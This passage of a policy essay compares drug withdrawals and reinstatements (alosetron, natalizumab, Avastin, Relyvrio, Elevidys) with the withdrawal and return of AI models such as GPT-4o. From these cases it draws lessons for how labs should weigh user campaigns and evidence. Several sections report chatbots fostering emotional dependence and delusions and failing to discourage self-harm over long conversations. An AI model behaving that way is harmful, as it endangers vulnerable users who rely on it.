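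The people who still use an old model differ from the average user, and GPT-4o's last subscribers were probably its most attached. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a survey of more than 4,000 users that accompanied the 28-day study OpenAI took part in. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use it more, but either way, if mainly the heaviest users stay with a model, a larger share of its users will be vulnerable.

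An average across all users can hide even a very high rate in a small group. Suppose 800,000 people still used GPT-4o and 5% of them showed heightened emotional attachment, over 30 times OpenAI's average. That would be 40,000 people, or about 3% of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show such attachment, so OpenAI's overall rate would barely change if they all recovered.

Short tests may also understate the danger to people with long chat histories. Moore and colleagues found that adding 350 earlier messages to a conversation raised how often models failed to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. Someone who has talked to the same model every night for a year may see behaviour that a 20-message test would miss.

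But the remaining users could also be at lower risk than those who left, because some people the model harmed will have quit and those who stayed may be the ones it suits.

Counts of known victims, by contrast, are skewed by how much people used each model. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of its 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 15 months, so it would probably have appeared in most cases even if it were no worse than other models. To compare models, a lab has to divide each model's cases by its total use, counting both how many people used it and for how long.

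### What only the lab can measure

OpenAI knows who used GPT-4o, which version they had, how long they talked and how often the router switched them to another model. It could publish the rates of suicidal planning and emotional reliance among users of each model without revealing any conversations. It could also adjust those rates for how much people used ChatGPT, and what they talked about, before they chose a model.

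When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, free users lost it for good, while subscribers got it back within days. OpenAI could match heavy free users with subscribers who had behaved similarly until then, and compare signs of distress in the following months. The result would be imperfect, because subscribers differ from free users in other ways and GPT-5 changed in October, but it would be better evidence than petitions.

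A lab's logs don't show what happens to people after they stop using its products. If someone leaves ChatGPT after losing GPT-4o, OpenAI can't tell whether they are happily seeing friends, using a more dangerous app or in hospital. Before removing a model, a lab could ask users whether researchers may contact them afterwards. Doctors could help too. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which tested chatbots on simulated delusions, recommends that clinicians routinely record vulnerable patients' chatbot use.

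The best evidence would come from removing a model in two stages. A lab could remove it for a random half of users in March and for the rest in June. If the lab followed both groups, including people who left its service, any difference between them before June would show the combined effect of losing the model and switching to whatever people used instead. The second group would be exposed to the model's risks for three more months, so a lab shouldn't do this when it already has strong evidence of severe danger.

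## What happened to withdrawn drugs that patients got back?

Patients with irritable bowel syndrome regained access to alosetron in 2002, and patients with multiple sclerosis to natalizumab in 2006. Researchers kept counting cases of harm for years afterwards. Nobody has followed the users of a reinstated AI model for long enough to say whether its return was a mistake.

### Alosetron's nine months on the market

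Alosetron, which Glaxo Wellcome sold as Lotronex, was the first new drug in years for irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic disorder that causes abdominal pain with diarrhoea, constipation or both. The FDA approved it in February 2000 for women whose main symptom was diarrhoea. The benefit was modest, with FDA reviewers crediting the drug with improving symptoms in 10% to 20% of trial patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Moving to Revive Deadly Drug* (2001).

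The drug's two serious side effects were ischaemic colitis, in which too little blood reaches the bowel and part of it may die, and constipation so severe that it could obstruct or rupture the bowel. Four trial patients had developed ischaemic colitis before approval, but their cases were mild to moderate and cleared up when they stopped the drug. Worse cases followed once the drug was on sale (FDA, 2000; FDA, 2002).

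| Reports received by | Ischaemic colitis | Severe constipation | Deaths among these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2000 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 November 2000 | 49 | 21 | 3 |
| 8 March 2002 | 84 | 113 | 4 |

Glaxo withdrew the drug on 28 November 2000, but reports kept arriving, some about women still taking leftover pills. The FDA also heard of deaths outside these two groups. By April 2002, it had received reports of a total of 13 deaths and thought the drug had probably caused four of them, according to AccessWDUN's *FDA panel considers patients' pleas to bring back risky bowel drug* (2002).

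Pharmacies had filled about 514,000 prescriptions for alosetron, for roughly 275,000 people. Dividing the 84 reports of ischaemic colitis by 275,000 users gives a risk of about 1 in 3,300, which is a large underestimate. In one large trial, 10 of 1,819 women on alosetron developed the condition within 24 weeks, or 1 in 182, while none of the 899 women on traditional treatment did. Glaxo estimated the risk at 1 in 700. Doctors report only a small share of side effects, so a drug company that counts only the complaints it receives will badly underestimate a risk, and so will an AI lab that does the same.

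### Why Glaxo refused to sell it under restrictions

The restricted programme the FDA offered Glaxo would have limited alosetron to patients with the worst symptoms and to doctors certified to prescribe it. Glaxo's spokeswoman said the restrictions were so severe that the plan was "tantamount to withdrawal", according to California Healthline's *Glaxo Pulls Lotronex from Market*. The company also argued that its drug was no more dangerous than some other medicines, including pain relievers.

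Money probably explains much of this. Analysts had hoped for sales of a billion dollars, but fewer than 5% of cases of irritable bowel syndrome are severe. The sociologists Courtney Davis and John Abraham later obtained internal FDA documents about the case. According to the summary of their work in *The "Emergent Patient-Industry Complex" and Regulatory Capture* (Brody, 2011), Glaxo did not think it commercially viable to supply only the few patients most likely to benefit. When the drug returned, it sold about $100 million a year.

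A company can therefore prefer to withdraw a drug completely rather than restrict it, even when restriction would be better for the sickest patients. An AI lab has a similar incentive, because keeping a large model running for a few thousand screened users would cost a lot per person and bring in very little revenue.

### The patients' campaign

Patients began writing to Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, within weeks. Carol Clay of Arizona told the Los Angeles Times that before Lotronex she had been afraid to leave her house in case she couldn't find a bathroom. She said she desperately needed the drug back, though she added that other medicines had since improved her symptoms.

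Two groups led the campaign. Glaxo openly funded one, the International Foundation for Functional Gastrointestinal Disorders. The other, the Lotronex Action Group, appeared to be a grassroots organisation. An FDA insider suspected that industry was behind it, but nobody proved a connection.

Campaigners presented surveys at a public hearing in April 2002. In *Testimony to FDA April 23, 2002*, Norton (2002) described the foundation's telephone survey of 350 people with the condition. Respondents had tried 281 different treatments between them, and fewer than a third of respondents were satisfied with what they used. In *FDA Advisory Committee for Lotronex*, Roberts (2002), the Action Group's coordinator, presented surveys by a self-help group he had founded. In these, 96% of patients said they would sign a consent form. Only 59% of the drug's users reported no side effects, and 1% reported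 ischaemic colitis. If that 1% is right, the risk was higher than Glaxo had admitted, but 485 volunteers are too few for a reliable estimate.

Patients who testified about the drug's benefits could not know what would have happened without it. *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, given by Wolfe and Stolley at the same hearing, cites a review of 27 trials of treatments for irritable bowel syndrome. Typically, 47% of patients improved on a placebo, and the treatment added about 16 percentage points. At those rates, about 63 of every 100 treated patients would improve, but 47 of them, or about three quarters, would have improved on a placebo.

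Their testimony was better evidence about the illness. A doctor who thinks of irritable bowel syndrome as an inconvenience will set the acceptable risk too low, and patients can correct that. Woodcock gave one campaigner good advice when she wrote that patients should make sure officials heard how severe the condition was, but she was also an official who would help decide the outcome.

According to Davis and Abraham, nobody who had nearly died of ischaemic colitis spoke at the hearing. One such patient, Terry Romeo, a doctor's office manager in Pennsylvania, had taken the drug for about three weeks in 2000 before surgeons removed her colon. She told the Los Angeles Times that the drug should never return.

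### The terms of the return

The FDA allowed alosetron back in June 2002, and its maker, by then GlaxoSmithKline, relaunched it that November. It was now approved only for women with severe, diarrhoea-predominant irritable bowel syndrome who had not responded to conventional treatment. This excluded Corey Miller, an Atlanta architect who had rushed between pharmacies to stockpile the drug in 2000 and joined the campaigners at the hearing.

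*Bowel drug to go back on market* (2002) sets out the other conditions:

- Doctors had to enrol with the manufacturer and declare that they were qualified, promise to explain the risks, and report serious side effects.
- Each patient signed an agreement saying that she understood the risks and would follow the instructions.
- Pharmacists were asked to fill only prescriptions that carried a special sticker from an enrolled doctor.
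- Patients started on 1 milligram a day, half the original dose, and were told to stop if a higher dose didn't help within four weeks.

FDA staff had suggested a stricter plan, in which only gastroenterologists would prescribe the drug, patients and pharmacists would register, and doctors would monitor patients regularly. According to Wolfe and Stolley, the company's plan left out these requirements. Nobody checked the doctors' declarations. Public Citizen, the consumer group where Wolfe and Stolley worked, also pointed out that trials had not shown the lower dose to work better than a placebo.

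Public Citizen's *Letter on Dangers of Alosetron (Lotronex)* proposed a different rule, under which only former users who had suffered no adverse reaction could take the drug, with close monitoring. The group thought this access would have to be run as a research programme, as it had been for two other withdrawn drugs, phenformin and cisapride.

The FDA's *Lotronex Information* (2002), a letter to patients, distinguished people with severe disease who had done well on the drug from people who had never tried it. The agency thought the risks would outweigh the benefits for many new patients. But the final terms allowed new patients to take the drug if their disease was severe.

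A patient's past success with alosetron was some evidence that she would benefit again, but weaker evidence that she would be safe. Zili Li, an FDA epidemiologist, had found that a woman's chance of developing ischaemic colitis grew the longer she took the drug. A lab should be equally cautious about a user who has been happy with a model for a year, because emotional reliance can also build up over time.

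### Did the restrictions make the drug safer?

Far fewer people took alosetron after its return. By early 2004 the company estimated that 9,365 patients had used it, compared with 275,000 in its original nine months. But a fifth of prescriptions came from doctors who had not enrolled in the programme, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Lotronex* (2004). Wolfe (2004), in *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, reported that a fifth of patients did not meet all the criteria for severe disease.

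Doctors also failed to keep their promise to report harm. In the programme's first year or so, none of the eight cases of severe constipation was reported by the doctor who had prescribed the drug. Patients reported most of the serious cases through a follow-up survey. If a lab relies on clinicians or resellers to supervise access to a model, it should also ask users directly how they are doing.

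The main study of the restricted drug, *Ischemic colitis and complications of constipation associated with the use of alosetron* (2010), covered 29,072 patients and 203,939 prescriptions up to June 2008. For every 1,000 years of use, there were 0.95 cases of ischaemic colitis and 0.36 of severe constipation, rates similar to those before the withdrawal. But no patient with either condition needed surgery or died.

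The restrictions therefore did little to stop people who took the drug from developing ischaemic colitis. The number of cases fell because fewer people took it. It is less clear whether the cases also became milder. At the old rate of reported deaths per prescription, one or two patients would have died by 2008, so the absence of deaths could easily be chance. At the old rate of operations, there would have been about 18, and chance is much less likely to explain why there were none. Doctors and patients may have recognised trouble sooner and stopped the drug in time.

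Even the difference in operations calls for caution, because the earlier figures include every report the FDA received, while the later study counted only cases that passed a review. Wolfe also described a patient who had exploratory surgery for an obstructed bowel in the programme's first year. Still, a difference this large probably reflects some real improvement.

Tong, Nicandro and colleagues (2013) found much the same pattern in a follow-up to the end of 2011, *A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety*. They counted 29 cases of ischaemic colitis and seven of severe constipation. The rate of severe constipation had fallen over the years, but the rate of ischaemic colitis had not.

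### How the programme ended

The paperwork was cumbersome. *Decision to waive the requirement for a single, shared system REMS program* (Conner, 2015) explains that doctors could not send prescriptions by phone, fax or computer, because the pharmacist needed to see the sticker on paper. The programme also became a way to hold back a competitor. US law required a maker of generic alosetron to share a safety programme with the brand's new owner, Prometheus, which had an incentive not to agree to one. After more than three years of failed talks, the FDA let the generic company run its own programme.

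In July 2013, an FDA advisory panel recommended dropping the sticker check. Thirteen of its 18 members wanted pharmacies' computers to check that the doctor was certified, while only one preferred voluntary training, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel votes to ease Lotronex REMS* (2013). But in 2016, the FDA removed the sticker and made the training voluntary.

The FDA ended the programme in November 2023, as its staff explained in Healio (2023), but the warnings stayed on the label. According to the agency's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*, reports of the two side effects had been stable since 2002, severe outcomes had not increased after 2016, and fewer people were taking the drug now that there were alternatives.

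The FDA also pointed to a study of insurance records from its Sentinel Initiative, covering 4,660 people who started alosetron between 2016 and mid-2020. The results are less reassuring than the FDA's summary. Depending on how the researchers defined ischaemic colitis, the rate ranged from zero to 9.8 cases per 1,000 years of use. About 9% of the new users were men, although the drug was approved only for women. New use appears to have fallen, from 1,387 people in 2016 to 871 in 2019, and the FDA was able to relax the rules because hardly anyone still wanted the drug.

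### A captured regulator or a victory for patients?

Critics thought the FDA had served the company instead of the public. Horton edited The Lancet, which had published one of the trials behind the drug's approval. In *Lotronex and the FDA* (2001), he reported that FDA scientists who raised concerns felt intimidated and that their superiors excluded them from later discussions. Agency scientists had written in a November 2000 memo that early warning of the drug's worst effects was "clearly not feasible". The official advice was for women to stop taking the drug if their abdominal pain got worse, but that pain was the main reason they were taking it.

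Horton also described private negotiations between Woodcock and the company over the drug's return. The Los Angeles Times published emails that support his account. A company executive worried that outside advisers might reject what the two sides had agreed, and Woodcock called that "a real liability". Officials expected to let the advisers discuss only the conditions of a return, not whether the drug should return. The company denied having a back channel and said its scientists were meeting FDA scientists to plan how to manage the risks.

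After the FDA's decision, Moynihan (2002) reported in the BMJ article *Alosetron* that senior members of the agency's own advisory committee were warning of more deaths. Wolfe predicted that the FDA would have to ban the drug again.

Patients saw the same events differently. The FDA had given a person with irritable bowel syndrome a seat on the committee and accepted that some adults would knowingly take a small risk of a terrible outcome to be able to leave the house. *How patients' voices can change drug approval* (2018), from PFMD, a group that promotes patients' involvement in medicine, presents the case as one where patients and regulators got the balance right.

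The critics were right about the process. An official who privately agrees on terms with a company, then worries that independent advisers might disagree, has made their advice nearly worthless. But regulatory capture doesn't fully explain the outcome, because the FDA had offered restricted sales before the campaign began, and it was Glaxo that changed its mind. The second ban that Wolfe predicted never came, though partly because so few people took the drug.

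An AI lab that reconsiders a withdrawn model negotiates only with itself, and nobody outside may ever see the emails.

### Natalizumab and its registry

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, was a much better drug and treated a more serious disease. Multiple sclerosis damages the brain and spinal cord and can leave people unable to walk. In a trial of 942 patients, natalizumab cut relapses by 68% and the risk of lasting progression of disability by 42% over two years, according to *Disease Modifying Strategies in Multiple Sclerosis*. The FDA approved it in November 2004.

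Three months later the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, suspended sales. Three trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection caused by the JC virus, which many people carry harmlessly. Two of them died. *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* describes how doctors then reviewed everyone who had received the drug in trials, and how the FDA weighed the risk of PML against the benefits before letting natalizumab return in June 2006. Patients had campaigned for this drug's return too, as PFMD notes. Controlled trials had already made its benefit clear, so the case for bringing it back did not depend on patients' testimony that it worked.

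Both multiple sclerosis patients with PML had been in a trial that combined natalizumab with another drug, so the FDA now approved it only for use on its own. *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* explains that, as another condition, doctors and patients had to enrol in a programme called TOUCH. Staff complete a checklist before each infusion, and the doctor decides every six months whether the patient should continue, according to *Melanoma complicating treatment with natalizumab for multiple sclerosis*.

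A drug that staff infuse every four weeks is easier to control than a pill, because patients can't stockpile it and staff can check for problems at each visit. A lab has similar control over a model on its own servers, since it can check or end access at any session. If the lab published the weights, it would lose that control, much as a doctor would by handing out a lifetime's supply of pills.

The registry did not prevent PML. According to *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*, about 4 in every 1,000 patients treated worldwide have developed it, and 70% to 75% of those survive, which means roughly one death per 1,000 patients. Regulators and patients have accepted this risk because untreated multiple sclerosis is so damaging.

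### The test that sorted patients by risk

After the drug returned, researchers identified three risk factors for PML: antibodies to the JC virus, which show that the patient has been infected with it; earlier treatment with drugs that suppress the immune system; and more than two years on natalizumab. The risk is below 0.1 in 1,000 for patients without the antibodies and as high as 23 in 1,000 for those with all three risk factors.

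A blood test for the antibodies therefore made the decision easier by separating patients according to their risk. A patient who tests negative can take natalizumab with little fear of PML, while one who tests positive and has taken it for two years may want to switch drugs, unless the others haven't worked. Before the test, doctors would have had to quote both patients the same average risk.

Between 8.5% and 10.3% of patients who test negative turn positive each year, so doctors should repeat the test every six months, but they don't always do so. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the programme for not requiring doctors to run the test or report its result, which leaves out the most useful information about who is in danger.

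Alosetron never had such a test. Doctors knew to avoid giving it to patients who were already constipated, but they could not tell which of the others would be harmed, and the early symptoms of ischaemic colitis looked like those of the disease being treated. GPT-4o is more like alosetron. A man may talk to it every night because he is lonely, and becoming lonelier is also a sign that it is harming him. If researchers found something that predicted which users would become delusional or dependent, as the antibodies predict PML, a lab could offer a withdrawn model to everyone else. The lab would need to repeat the check, because a user's circumstances can change as well.

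### What had changed by the time each drug returned?

| | Alosetron | Natalizumab |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Risk looked higher than at withdrawal, and still hard to predict | Doctors had reviewed the trial patients for further cases |
| Evidence of benefit | Modest, with none for the new starting dose | Strong from the start |
| Who could have it | Only women with severe disease whom other treatments had failed | Patients with relapsing disease, without the drug combination used in one trial |
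| Safeguards | Doctors' own declarations, signed agreements and stickers | Compulsory registry, checks before each infusion and every six months |
| Pressure | Heavy, and partly from a group the company funded | Patients campaigned |

The new evidence weakened the case for bringing back alosetron, but limiting the drug to a narrower group of patients strengthened that case. The FDA had already known in November 2000 that severely ill patients stood to gain most. The biggest change was that the company now accepted restrictions, after patients had shown that they still wanted the drug and the FDA had settled for softer terms than its staff had suggested. For natalizumab, the safety review and the registry would have justified reconsidering the drug even without a campaign.

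Tegaserod, another drug for irritable bowel syndrome, is more like natalizumab. Novartis stopped selling it in the United States in 2007 after trial data linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A later owner sought its return, and US WorldMeds' *FDA GIDAC and DSaRM Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2018) presented the case to the FDA's advisers. In 2019 the FDA allowed it back for women under 65 who had never had a heart attack or stroke. People with that history were easy to identify, so the rule could exclude many of the patients most at risk.

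By this standard, OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 looks worse than the return of alosetron. OpenAI brought the model back within days, which left no time to gather new evidence about its safety, and added no safeguard until it introduced the router in September. It did restrict access, but to paying users rather than to those at lower risk or with greater need. Anthropic's Fable 5 at least came back with a new filter aimed at the flaw that caused its suspension.

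## What happened when regulators and drug companies faced patient campaigns?

The FDA let alosetron and natalizumab return after patients campaigned for them, but in 2011 it refused when women with breast cancer pleaded to keep the drug Avastin. In 2022 it approved a drug that people with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, had sought for years. The maker withdrew it 18 months later because it didn't work.

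### Avastin

Avastin (bevacizumab) cuts off the blood supply to tumours. In February 2008 the FDA let Genentech sell it for use with chemotherapy against breast cancer that had spread. This was an "accelerated" approval (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). The FDA grants these on early evidence and expects the company to confirm the benefit in further trials.

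The early evidence was that tumours took longer to grow, but nobody had shown that women lived longer. According to *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*, the FDA went against its advisers' vote, and Genentech's shares rose by more than 8% after the decision. Some experts thought proof of longer survival would come in time. The National Breast Cancer Coalition Fund, a patient group, worried that the FDA was lowering its standards.

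By July 2010 two more trials had reported. Neither found that women on the drug lived longer, and the delay in tumour growth was smaller than in the original trial. None of the three trials found a better quality of life, and all found more serious side effects, such as severe bleeding. The FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 to end the breast cancer approval. Genentech disagreed and asked for a public hearing, the first of its kind.

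At a two-day FDA hearing in June 2011, patients who believed that Avastin was keeping them alive begged the agency not to take it away. The agency's advisers still voted 6 to 0 against the drug, Managed Healthcare Executive reported. In November, FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg sided with the advisers in a 69-page decision, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Pulls Approval Of Avastin For Breast Cancer*.

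Some of the women who spoke had probably lived much longer than their doctors expected. But some patients do well on any treatment, and they are the ones fit enough to travel to a hearing.

Hamburg also considered keeping the drug approved for a smaller group of women. Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim* reports that she rejected this because Genentech had not identified any group for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Genentech accepted the decision and ran another trial to test whether a protein in the blood could identify the women who benefited most. Avastin again delayed tumour growth, but the protein did not identify those women.

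After the FDA withdrew its approval of Avastin for breast cancer, the drug stayed on sale for other cancers. Doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer, though insurers had less reason to pay. Removing a model from a lab's servers is more final, so the lab has reason to hear users out as carefully as FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg did.

### Relyvrio

ALS destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and most patients die within a few years. Relyvrio, an ALS drug from a small company called Amylyx, had done well in one modest trial. In March 2022 the FDA's advisers narrowly voted against it. At a second meeting in September, Amylyx said it would withdraw the drug if a larger trial, already under way, failed. This time most of the advisers voted in favour, and the FDA approved Relyvrio that month. The approval followed a years-long campaign by patients, according to Value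 the Markets' *ALS drug will be pulled from US market*.

The larger trial had 664 participants, and the drug did no better than a placebo. On 4 April 2024 Amylyx announced that it would withdraw Relyvrio. Storey (2024), in *ALS Patients Lose Another Treatment Option*, notes that this kept the company's 2022 promise. Amylyx also laid off 70% of its more than 350 employees.

Amylyx stopped supplying new patients the same day. Amylyx (2024) said existing patients in the United States and Canada who wanted to continue could get the drug free after talking to their doctor. The offer mattered because insurers had little reason to keep paying. For example, North Carolina's public insurance programme, NC Medicaid, ended normal coverage at once.

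This is an existing-user clause, and it improves on Replika's because a doctor discusses the decision with each patient and the company earns nothing from those who stay. It suited Relyvrio because the drug's main fault was that it didn't work, so a patient who took it for another year risked little beyond false hope. Such a clause is less suitable for a model that encourages delusions, since each further month of use may do harm.

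The campaigners were wrong about Relyvrio, but their request was reasonable. Someone with two years to live can't wait two years for a trial, and may sensibly take a drug that seems fairly safe and has even a modest chance of working. The argument is weaker for GPT-4o, whose users can switch to another chatbot while researchers find out whether the old one is dangerous.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys and eventually leaves them unable to walk. In 2025 its maker, Sarepta, stopped all American shipments, then resumed some a week later.

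| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| By June | Two patients had died of acute liver failure. Sarepta paused treatment for patients who could no longer walk |
| 18 July | After a third death, in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy, the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused |
| 21 July | Sarepta agreed to stop from the end of the next day |
| 28 July | The FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk |
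| November | The FDA removed patients who can't walk from the label and added a boxed warning about liver failure |

Pharmaceutical Technology lists the deaths and pauses up to July in order. CGTLive (2025) describes the FDA's request as informal, so Sarepta could refuse, though not easily. When the company reversed its position, it explained that it needed the FDA's cooperation on a new label.

Families had a lot to lose from a delay, because a boy who loses the ability to walk while he waits may never qualify for treatment. Sarepta (2025) acknowledged in its letter to families that some already had treatment scheduled. The patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025) posted updates within hours of the FDA's request. After the pause, it wrote in *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) that the events had been unsettling for the community.

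Conservative commentators also attacked Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies. He left the agency on 29 July and returned in August.

The FDA was under pressure when it let shipments of Elevidys resume, but it also had new evidence. It had been investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received the therapy. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that American and Brazilian authorities concluded that the therapy had not caused his death. The FDA then reopened access only for patients who could walk, and the November label kept that limit, although the families of the other patients wanted the therapy just as much. The pressure may have made the FDA work faster, but it doesn't explain why the agency excluded patients who couldn't walk.

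A lab could handle a suspected hazard in much the same way. Suppose a lab suspends a model after three users die by suicide in one month. On the first day, the lab could say what it wants to find out, such as whether the model encouraged the suicides, and which users would get access back if it didn't. Campaigners would then know what finding they were waiting for.

### When campaigners improve the evidence

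The campaign by AIDS activists is the best argument for listening to campaigns. In the 1980s people with AIDS were dying while drugs went through years of testing, and in October 1988 the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in protest. Its members wanted faster access to drugs, but they had also studied clinical trials and could explain their flaws. Some trials barred participants from taking other medicines that were keeping them alive. Under such a rule, people avoid the trial, drop out, or lie about what they take, and any of these spoils the results.

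Researchers came to accept many of these criticisms and brought activists into the planning of trials. Officials also set up a "parallel track" that let people who could not join a trial get the experimental drug while the trial continued. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which it later used for Avastin. Some activists then worried that drugs were being approved with too little evidence, and in 1994 the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA to require a larger trial of a new AIDS drug before approving it.

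The activists faced a disease that would kill them without treatment, and they could name specific defects in the way researchers tested drugs. A petition for GPT-4o lacks both, but campaigners for a model could develop specific criticisms of how it was tested. They could ask OpenAI to let outside clinicians compare GPT-4o with its successors, and they could help choose what to measure. Wu points out that users know what a model does in their own lives, and that knowledge would improve the test whatever the result.

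### Who pays for patient groups?

Glaxo's support for one of the groups that campaigned for alosetron was not unusual. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined 104 of the largest American patient groups. At least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on their board. Only one group said that it refused such money.

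The amounts are harder to determine because most groups publish donations in broad ranges, such as "over $1 million". Of the 59 groups that gave any amounts, at least 23 received $1 million or more a year from industry. At least 11 got a tenth or more of their revenue from industry. That number could be much higher, because the figures for 28 others were too vague to calculate a share.

Smaller groups take company money as well. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* describes a survey of 289 leaders of patient groups with a median revenue of nearly $300,000. Two thirds of the groups had some industry funding, and 12% of those got more than half their money from industry. Only 8% of the leaders said they felt pressure to conform to donors' wishes, though few people would admit this even in a survey.

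According to Penn LDI's *Shining a light on relationships between industry and patient advocacy groups*, 14 companies gave patient groups more than $116 million in 2015, over $50 million more than they spent on lobbying. American law requires companies to report their payments to doctors but not those to patient groups. McCoy and his co-authors wanted Congress to close that gap.

The groups' umbrella body, the National Health Council, defended them. In *National Health Council Statement on NEJM Conflict of Interest Article*, its chief executive, Boutin (2017), pointed out that members must meet 38 standards, 16 of which protect their independence from companies. But McCoy and colleagues found a published policy on conflicts with donors at only 12 of the 104 groups. Others may have had unpublished policies, but outsiders can't check those.

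By funding people who already want its drug, a company can distort a debate without changing anyone's mind. Those people can then afford staff and plane tickets, while the people the drug injured have to organise on their own.

The campaign for GPT-4o is different because it opposes the company that made the product. Businesses that resell the model or compete with OpenAI have the most to gain from it. Nothing suggests that either group has paid campaigners, but a lab that holds a hearing should ask every speaker about financial ties. It should ask its own staff too, since the lab may earn more from keeping a popular model than from withdrawing it.

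### Does public testimony change the outcome?

The FDA's advisory committees usually set aside an hour for the public to speak. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* describes a study in which Leah Rand and others analysed 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Of all speakers, 82% wanted the FDA to approve the drug, as did 99% of patients and relatives with experience of it. Public health advocates from organisations not tied to one disease were the only group that mostly opposed approval, with 72% against.

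Almost no drug satisfies 99% of the people who take it. Trials include people who got no better or who stopped because of side effects, but they rarely speak at FDA drug-approval hearings. In the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025), Rand said the main unanswered question is why they are missing. Travel may be part of the reason. Most patients can't afford a weekday trip to Maryland, so the drug company flies in the ones it knows about.

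In the same study, 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and they were 11% more likely than the rest to support approval. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1 for speakers with financial conflicts. These results are closer to the 11% figure than they look, because when nearly everyone is in favour, even a large increase in the odds adds little to the percentage who support approval. If 80% of speakers without a conflict support a drug, the odds are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 3 makes them 12 to 1, which means 92% of speakers with a conflict support it, so they are 15% more likely to do so.

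It is less clear whether any of this sways the committees. 3D Communications' *Do Public Hearing Participants Influence Outcomes of FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?* looked at 193 meetings on new drugs and devices. Committees voted for approval 79% of the time when most speakers were in favour, and 50% when most were against. 3D Communications coaches companies for these meetings, so it benefits if they believe speakers matter. The figures also don't show that speakers changed any votes, because a good drug will attract both grateful patients and favourable experts. In the firm's surveys, though, about four in five committee members said public comments could influence their vote.

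The evidence on the FDA's own decisions is also thin. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* found that the agency departed from its committees' advice 22% of the time, and that this rate did not vary with what public speakers had said. But testimony could already have affected the committees' advice.

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 studies of such influences in 35 years of research. Ten mainly measured how fast the FDA decided. One found quicker reviews for diseases with wealthy advocacy groups and more media coverage. This suggests that campaigns can speed up a regulator's decisions, but not that they make it approve drugs it would otherwise reject.

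A lab could measure how hearing from users affects its own reviewers with little extra work. Each reviewer would read the safety evidence and write down a provisional decision, then hear from users and decide again. Anyone who changed their mind would have to name the new fact that changed it. "A blind user showed us that the new app doesn't work with her screen reader" is a good reason. "The letters were heartbreaking" is a reason to plan for how removal will hurt users, but it isn't evidence about whether the model is safe.

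### Advisers whom the agency can ignore

An advisory committee separates the people who weigh the evidence from those under pressure. The FDA's committees consist mainly of outside experts, with some representatives of patients and industry. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains that members may not take part in a meeting that could affect their own finances, although it calls for the FDA to be more open about how it applies this rule. The committees only advise, but the FDA followed them in 262 of 298 cases, according to a count cited by Rand.

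Two of the exceptions came after strong patient campaigns. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, another Duchenne drug from Sarepta, although its advisers had voted 7 to 3 against. According to Forrest and colleagues, the head of the drug centre overruled her own scientists and had mentioned that a rejection would endanger the company's finances. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* quotes a protest by Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, who thought the agency should ask patients what matters to them but not approve drugs on "anecdotal testimony that is not corroborated by data".

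A lab should also follow Unger's distinction, asking users what they would lose and how much that would matter to them, but getting its evidence that the model is safe from other sources.

The other case is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug whose effectiveness the FDA's advisers questioned in November 2020. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* recounts that patient groups then held a "listening session" with the agency's leaders, after which one official said that patients were willing to accept some uncertainty. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, and a Congressional inquiry later criticised the agency's unusually close work with the company. Patients were entitled to accept that uncertainty, but the leaders heard their view in a separate meeting after the advisers had spoken. A lab should hear campaigners on the record and before its advisers vote, so that the advisers can respond.

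Committees also depend on the agency wanting their advice. Forrest's team cites a fall in the share of new drugs reviewed by a committee, from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, and Rand said in late 2025 that the current administration had cancelled nearly all the meetings. A lab will likewise be tempted to skip a panel when it expects an unwelcome answer. It could remove that choice by announcing in advance which events trigger a review, such as any safety withdrawal that affects more than 10,000 people.

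Having a committee also doesn't settle how much a patient's story should count. *Ethics and Effects of Individual Patient Testimonies in Public Health Decision Making*, the Greenwall Foundation's announcement of the grant for Rand's project, notes that no regulatory or ethical guidance exists on this.

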